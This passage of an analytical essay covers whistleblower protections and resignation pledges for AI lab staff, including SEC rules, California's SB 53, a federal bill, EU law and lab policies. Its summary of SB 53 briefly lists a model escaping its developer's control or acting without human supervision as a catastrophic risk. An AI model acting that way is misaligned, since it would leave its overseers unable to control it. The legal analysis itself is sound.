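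| Who would pay | Each person who left | Mostly the company, as Microsoft would match pay | The company and its owners |
| Result | Disputed | Never tested | Kept |

Three cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. The weapons pledge was probably weakened a good deal because no specific event required signatories to act. Google dropped its ban in 2025, signed the contract in 2026 and may never learn how the Pentagon uses the models. At each step, a signatory could tell himself that the pledge applied to a later one, whereas Anthropic's leaders had to give an answer by Friday.

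It also matters whether management agrees with the staff. Anthropic's staff could support their company's position by doing nothing, and OpenAI's staff were siding with the executives who ran the company day to day. Google employees who signed the weapons pledge had to oppose their employer. In the laboratory experiments, people were worst at keeping their word when that meant defying someone in charge.

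Money alone can't explain the signatories' choices. Dean and Hassabis could presumably have afforded to leave, and other companies would have competed to hire them. But leaving would have meant giving up the project they had built and their say in it, which Hassabis plainly values and severance pay can't replace.

People risk less when they act together, but Turner feared that Google could break up a group by offering a few members $15 million each to stay. Suppose ten researchers agree to resign together, and each independently has a 90% chance of going through with it. If the plan needs all ten, it has a 35% chance of success. If bonuses cut each person's chance of resigning to 60%, the plan's chance of success falls below 1%. But if six resignations would be enough to change the company's mind, the plan's chance of success is over 99% without the bonuses and still 63% with them. Turner's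 solution was to rely on one person, Dean, with several senior colleagues ready to support him. That plan is harder to break up, but it fails if Dean decides against it.

A better pledge might read: "If my employer lets an army use our models to attack people without a human approving each strike, I will resign within 60 days, provided that five of the others named here do the same." Each signatory would know when to resign and that she wouldn't be resigning alone, and colleagues could see whether she had kept her word. But Hassabis's point about fixed lines applies to a pledge this precise. A company that wanted to keep its researchers could have a human approve 200 strikes with one click, and the pledge as written might not apply.

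## Laws and company policies that lower the cost of reporting

In the earlier example, an engineer valued reporting a dangerous model at $1.2 million, but its expected cost to her was $1.4 million, so she stayed silent. A law that gave her more than a 20% chance of recovering any equity she lost would bring the expected cost below $1.2 million, and she would report. Several laws and company policies now aim to lower that cost, but each covers only some people, some dangers and some ways of reporting.

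### Dangers that break no law

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. California's general law forbids employers to punish an employee for telling a government agency or a manager about conduct she reasonably believes is illegal. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this law does not cover contractors or reports of dangers that break no law. New York also protects employees who report a serious danger to even one person. Federal employees have similar protection, as do some private-sector workers, such as railway staff who report hazardous conditions.

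The law on a new technology can take years to settle. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, a service for sharing music files. When it began in 1999, nobody could be sure it was illegal. By the time courts had decided, new sites were using slightly different technology, and the Supreme Court did not rule against those until 2005.

Stephen Kohn, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, thinks the law already protects AI staff better than they believe. American employers can usually dismiss people for almost any reason, but courts in about 45 states, including California, make exceptions when a dismissal would harm public policy. Kohn told TechTarget, in remarks that Whistleblower Network News repeats, that these exceptions should cover an AI developer who has a valid concern about a catastrophe. He may be right, but an employee could find out only by losing her job and suing, so the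 exceptions do little to reduce the harm she expects when deciding whether to report.

### Rule 21F-17 and the complaint about OpenAI

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the agency's staff about a possible securities law violation, including by "threatening to enforce" a confidentiality agreement (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that a company can break the rule even if its contract never stopped anyone from reporting.

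AP's *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC in July 2024 to investigate OpenAI's agreements. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* reports their complaint that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. They also objected that staff needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and had to give up any reward for reporting.

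Republican senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Sam Altman on 1 August. He asked for the revised agreements and details of any SEC investigations. He also asked how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. Even one refusal would have been much stronger evidence of obstruction than the wording of a contract.

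There is no public sign that the SEC has taken action against OpenAI over the complaint, but the agency usually keeps its investigations confidential, so this isn't good evidence that the complaint was weak. OpenAI's later changes to its contracts would not have ruled out a penalty. In 2015, in its first case of this kind, the SEC penalised the engineering company KBR even though KBR had agreed to correct its wording. The agency still enforces the rule. In May 2026 it fined the retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from whistleblowing (Morrison Foerster, *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026*, 2026).

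The rule helps AI staff only if they have a securities violation to report. A lab might commit one by hiding a failed safety test from its investors, but probably not by releasing the model after telling them about the test.

### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, an AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

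The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) lets some employees report a danger that breaks no law. It calls them "covered employees" and defines them as those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". One such incident is losing control of a model in a way that injures someone. LawAI thinks "covered employees" could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team, and that courts may have to decide. The definition doesn't mention former employees, although most people who have spoken out about AI labs had left or were leaving.

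The danger must also come from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human supervision
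- escape the control of its developer or user

Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical cyberattack model might not meet this definition. They imagined attacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage, far below $1 billion, though crippled infrastructure could injure more than 50 people. A human user would have started the attacks, so a company could argue that the model was supervised.

But the company in their example also misrepresented its test results. SB 53 bans developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bans large developers from misleading people about whether they are following their own published safety rules. If the company's statements violated either ban, any employee, "covered" or not, could report them as illegal, even if the danger itself was lawful.

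Covered employees can report a catastrophic risk to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. LawAI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. Developers cannot use a contract to prevent these reports. They must also tell covered employees about their rights, and Luskin (2025) welcomes this requirement in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. Many lab employees don't know where to report, so a yearly notice could help even those who aren't afraid to do so.

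Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must give the whistleblower monthly updates and share reports with the company's directors at least every quarter, leaving out any director whom the report accuses. A warning sent through this channel would therefore reach the board even if executives dismissed it. Three months is a long wait, though, given how often labs release new models. LawAI adds that a company may be able to identify who sent an anonymous report, and that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid it from trying.

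If a company punishes a covered employee, she has to show that her report contributed to its decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. A court can intervene while the case continues, and it must consider whether the punishment would frighten other staff. The whistleblower's own lawsuit is a greater deterrent than the state's fine for retaliation, which is at most $10,000 per violation, or about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

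### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley and five other U.S. senators from both parties introduced a broader bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and contractors at any company, with no threshold for computing power or revenue. They could report violations of federal law, weak security that might let someone steal an advanced model, or a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could go to a regulator, law enforcement, a member of Congress or someone in authority at the company.

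The bill would also forbid employers from retaliating through the terms of "post-employment". A company could therefore be breaking the law if it excluded a former employee from share sales because she had spoken to a regulator, though a court would have to confirm that. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

Gitau and colleagues, who support the bill, want Congress to remove the words about a company's failure to respond. They argue that a whistleblower would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company responded inadequately, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. They somewhat overstate the burden, because the bill protects anyone who *reasonably believes* that the company has failed to respond. The wording is still a problem for someone who warns early, since the company may not have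 had time to respond.

They also want the bill to mention equity explicitly. An employee who won her case would get her job back, twice the pay she had missed, and compensation for other losses. But courts disagree about whether missed pay includes unvested shares. Suppose a dismissed engineer would have earned $300,000 in cash over the following year, and shares worth $2 million would have vested. If a court excluded the shares, double pay would be $600,000, about 26% of the $2.3 million she lost, instead of $4.6 million.

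The shortfall would be smaller for some employees. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures showing that Anthropic's engineers earn a median of about $557,000 a year, 44–57% of it in equity. For those engineers, twice their cash pay alone would replace 86–112% of a year's total pay. The shortfall is largest for people whose shares have risen sharply since they joined, who are often the senior staff best placed to notice a danger.

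A foreign employee who reports her company can lose her visa as well as money, because work visas usually depend on the employer. Gitau and colleagues propose letting her stay in the country and work while her complaint is pending. They also suggest presuming retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, fining companies up to 1% of their worldwide revenue, and protecting people who go public after other channels fail. They acknowledge that this last change would be unprecedented in the United States.

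Bullock and Arnold wrote in 2025 that the bill looked as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups backed the bill in a letter to the chairman of the committee responsible for it. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the protections their best chance of a vote. There is no public sign that Congress has enacted either version.

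Federal legislation could also weaken California's whistleblower protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal to override state AI laws for three years. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so if such a bill covered whistleblowing and offered narrower protection, Californian staff could be worse off.

### Europe

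The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A lab that ignored a serious danger could therefore be breaking EU law, in some cases where doing so is legal in the United States. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 was due to cover reports of such violations from 2 August 2026.

The directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and LawAI notes that it also covers family members. Such protection would matter in San Francisco, where couples often both work in AI. People can report directly to the authorities and can go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent, and they cannot sign away these rights.

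The AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025. Gitau and colleagues, two of whom advised the office on the tool, call it the world's first whistleblowing channel specifically for AI. An engineer in San Francisco could use it, but a European court could do little if her American employer then fired her.

Google DeepMind's London staff are outside the EU, but British law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a danger to someone's health or safety, even if their employer has broken no law. It also voids contract terms that would prevent such a report. Sofia Liguori and some of her London colleagues had contracts that banned them from criticising Google for life. That ban therefore couldn't stop them from reporting such a danger to a regulator, though it might still cover other criticism.

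| | Who can report | Lawful dangers | To whom | Silence clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | No | SEC | Illegal if they impede reports to the SEC |
| SB 53 | Covered employees; any employee for violations of law | Only catastrophic risks | Attorney General, federal authorities, management | Illegal if they prevent protected reports |
| Federal bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Substantial and specific dangers the company has mishandled | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, management | Cannot waive protection |
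| EU law | Anyone who learned of the problem through work | No, but neglecting a systemic risk is illegal | Authorities, management, the public as a last resort | Cannot waive protection |

### The labs' own policies

A company can protect more reports than the law requires, and OpenAI's written policies appear to go furthest in doing so. OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline in April 2024, a month before the scandal over its exit agreements, and published its whistleblowing policy after the scandal. OpenAI forbids retaliation and tells staff they may report to agencies including the SEC and California's Attorney General. A newer version of the policy has a separate procedure for AI safety concerns, so an employee doesn't have to present a worrying test result as misconduct.

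AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the expanded policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. AIWI had reviewed the earlier version and sent OpenAI suggestions, so it is not a neutral judge. Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that Anthropic had already taken similar steps.

Other companies have been more secretive. *Call on AI companies*, which predates Anthropic's changes, listed Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral and Anthropic as having no public policy. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Anthropic had published its three main reporting channels by November 2025, but gave details such as its protection for external reports only in answer to a survey.

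xAI told the institute that it kept its policy private because the policy applied only to xAI employees (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) reproduces the answer). That is a poor reason. People considering a job at xAI would benefit from reading the policy, and publishing it would let lawyers find its gaps before an employee relied on it.

A company can publish a policy without following it. OpenAI had the industry's most praised policy when its executives overruled two employees' warnings about monitoring, and when it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. Unless an employee can also go to court, the company alone decides whether it has kept its promise of "no retaliation."

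### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to restrict what staff tell outsiders. A leaked report detailing how a model's safeguards fail could help an attacker. Stolen model weights could give a hostile government a dangerous system without the developer's safeguards. The federal bill itself treats weak security as something staff should be able to report.

Companies also fear losing trade secrets to competitors. xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the case, finding that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026)). She allowed xAI to amend its case. Companies that expect to struggle in court have more reason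 to stop information from leaving.

Careless leaks could make internal safety discussions less honest by weakening trust between colleagues. An engineer who expects her messages to appear in a newspaper may write "the results need more work" instead of "this model is not safe to release".

These arguments are strong against publishing technical details but much weaker against reporting them to an official who must keep them secret. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets and security before they pass a report on. Federal trade secrets law also protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law, but it doesn't mention dangers that are legal.

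### Outside help

Even a well-protected employee needs to know her rights and be able to pay for a lawyer. AIWI connects insiders with lawyers, some of whom work for free, and offers grants for whistleblowers' legal defence. In the earlier example, each critic of a company faces a 10% chance of a lawsuit that costs $200,000 to defend. A fund could promise 100 such critics a full defence for about $2 million, because it would expect only ten to be sued. Covering damages for those who lost would be harder.

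AIWI's Third Opinion service helps employees who aren't yet sure that anything is wrong. An employee can anonymously ask independent experts a question without revealing confidential information, and she and AIWI choose the experts together. For example, she might ask how reliably a model should refuse requests about dangerous viruses before a company releases it. The answer could persuade her to report, or show her that she was mistaken before she risked her career.

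### A researcher who wants to warn an evaluator

Suppose a researcher on a California lab's safety team thinks the lab's next model could help an amateur make a virus capable of causing an epidemic. The lab has described the test results honestly and followed its own safety rules. It believes its safeguards are good enough, so the release is legal. The researcher thinks the safeguards are not good enough, and wants to show unpublished results to an outside evaluator who could tell whether she is right.

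Rule 21F-17 doesn't help her because the lab hasn't misled investors and the evaluator isn't the SEC. California's general law doesn't help either, since she has no violation to report.

Under SB 53, she is almost certainly a covered employee, and help with a biological weapon is one of the listed risks. If she has reasonable cause for her belief, the law protects her if she tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or her manager. It does not protect her if she sends the results to the evaluator, and the lab can then dismiss her for breaching confidentiality. A colleague in sales who had seen the same results would probably not be covered even for a report to the Attorney General.

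If both women reasonably believed that the lab's safeguards were an inadequate response, the federal bill would let them go to Congress or a regulator, and would protect them after they left the company. The bill would not protect a disclosure to an evaluator either. The European directive probably wouldn't cover a private conversation with an evaluator, because that would be neither a report to an authority nor a public disclosure.

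She could still talk to the evaluator if the lab authorised it, perhaps because it had already hired the evaluator to test the model. After the dismissals of October 2026, she would be wise to get that permission in writing. The evaluator's staff would also be at risk. Gitau and colleagues point out that the federal bill wouldn't protect evaluators from the lab they are examining, because the lab doesn't employ them. If an evaluator raised the alarm, the lab could end the evaluator's access.

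Her safest course is to see a lawyer, report to the Attorney General and suggest the evaluator as someone who could check her findings. But LawAI doubts that the Attorney General's office has the expertise to judge such a report, or a clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. The evaluator could better judge whether she is right, but she can't safely approach it. A law could solve this by letting officials appoint evaluators to receive such reports under a duty of secrecy, which would also meet most of the companies' objections.

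### Use of the new channels

Nobody has yet published evidence that AI staff are using the new legal channels. California's Attorney General must start publishing yearly summaries of reports from covered employees on 1 January 2027. No figures are public for the AI Office's tool or OpenAI's hotline.

Like the publicly known cases, the Californian figures won't show what share of employees who saw a danger reported it, because they will leave out those who stayed silent. But if the Attorney General published the numbers of named and anonymous reports, a growing share of named reports would suggest that staff had begun to trust the law.
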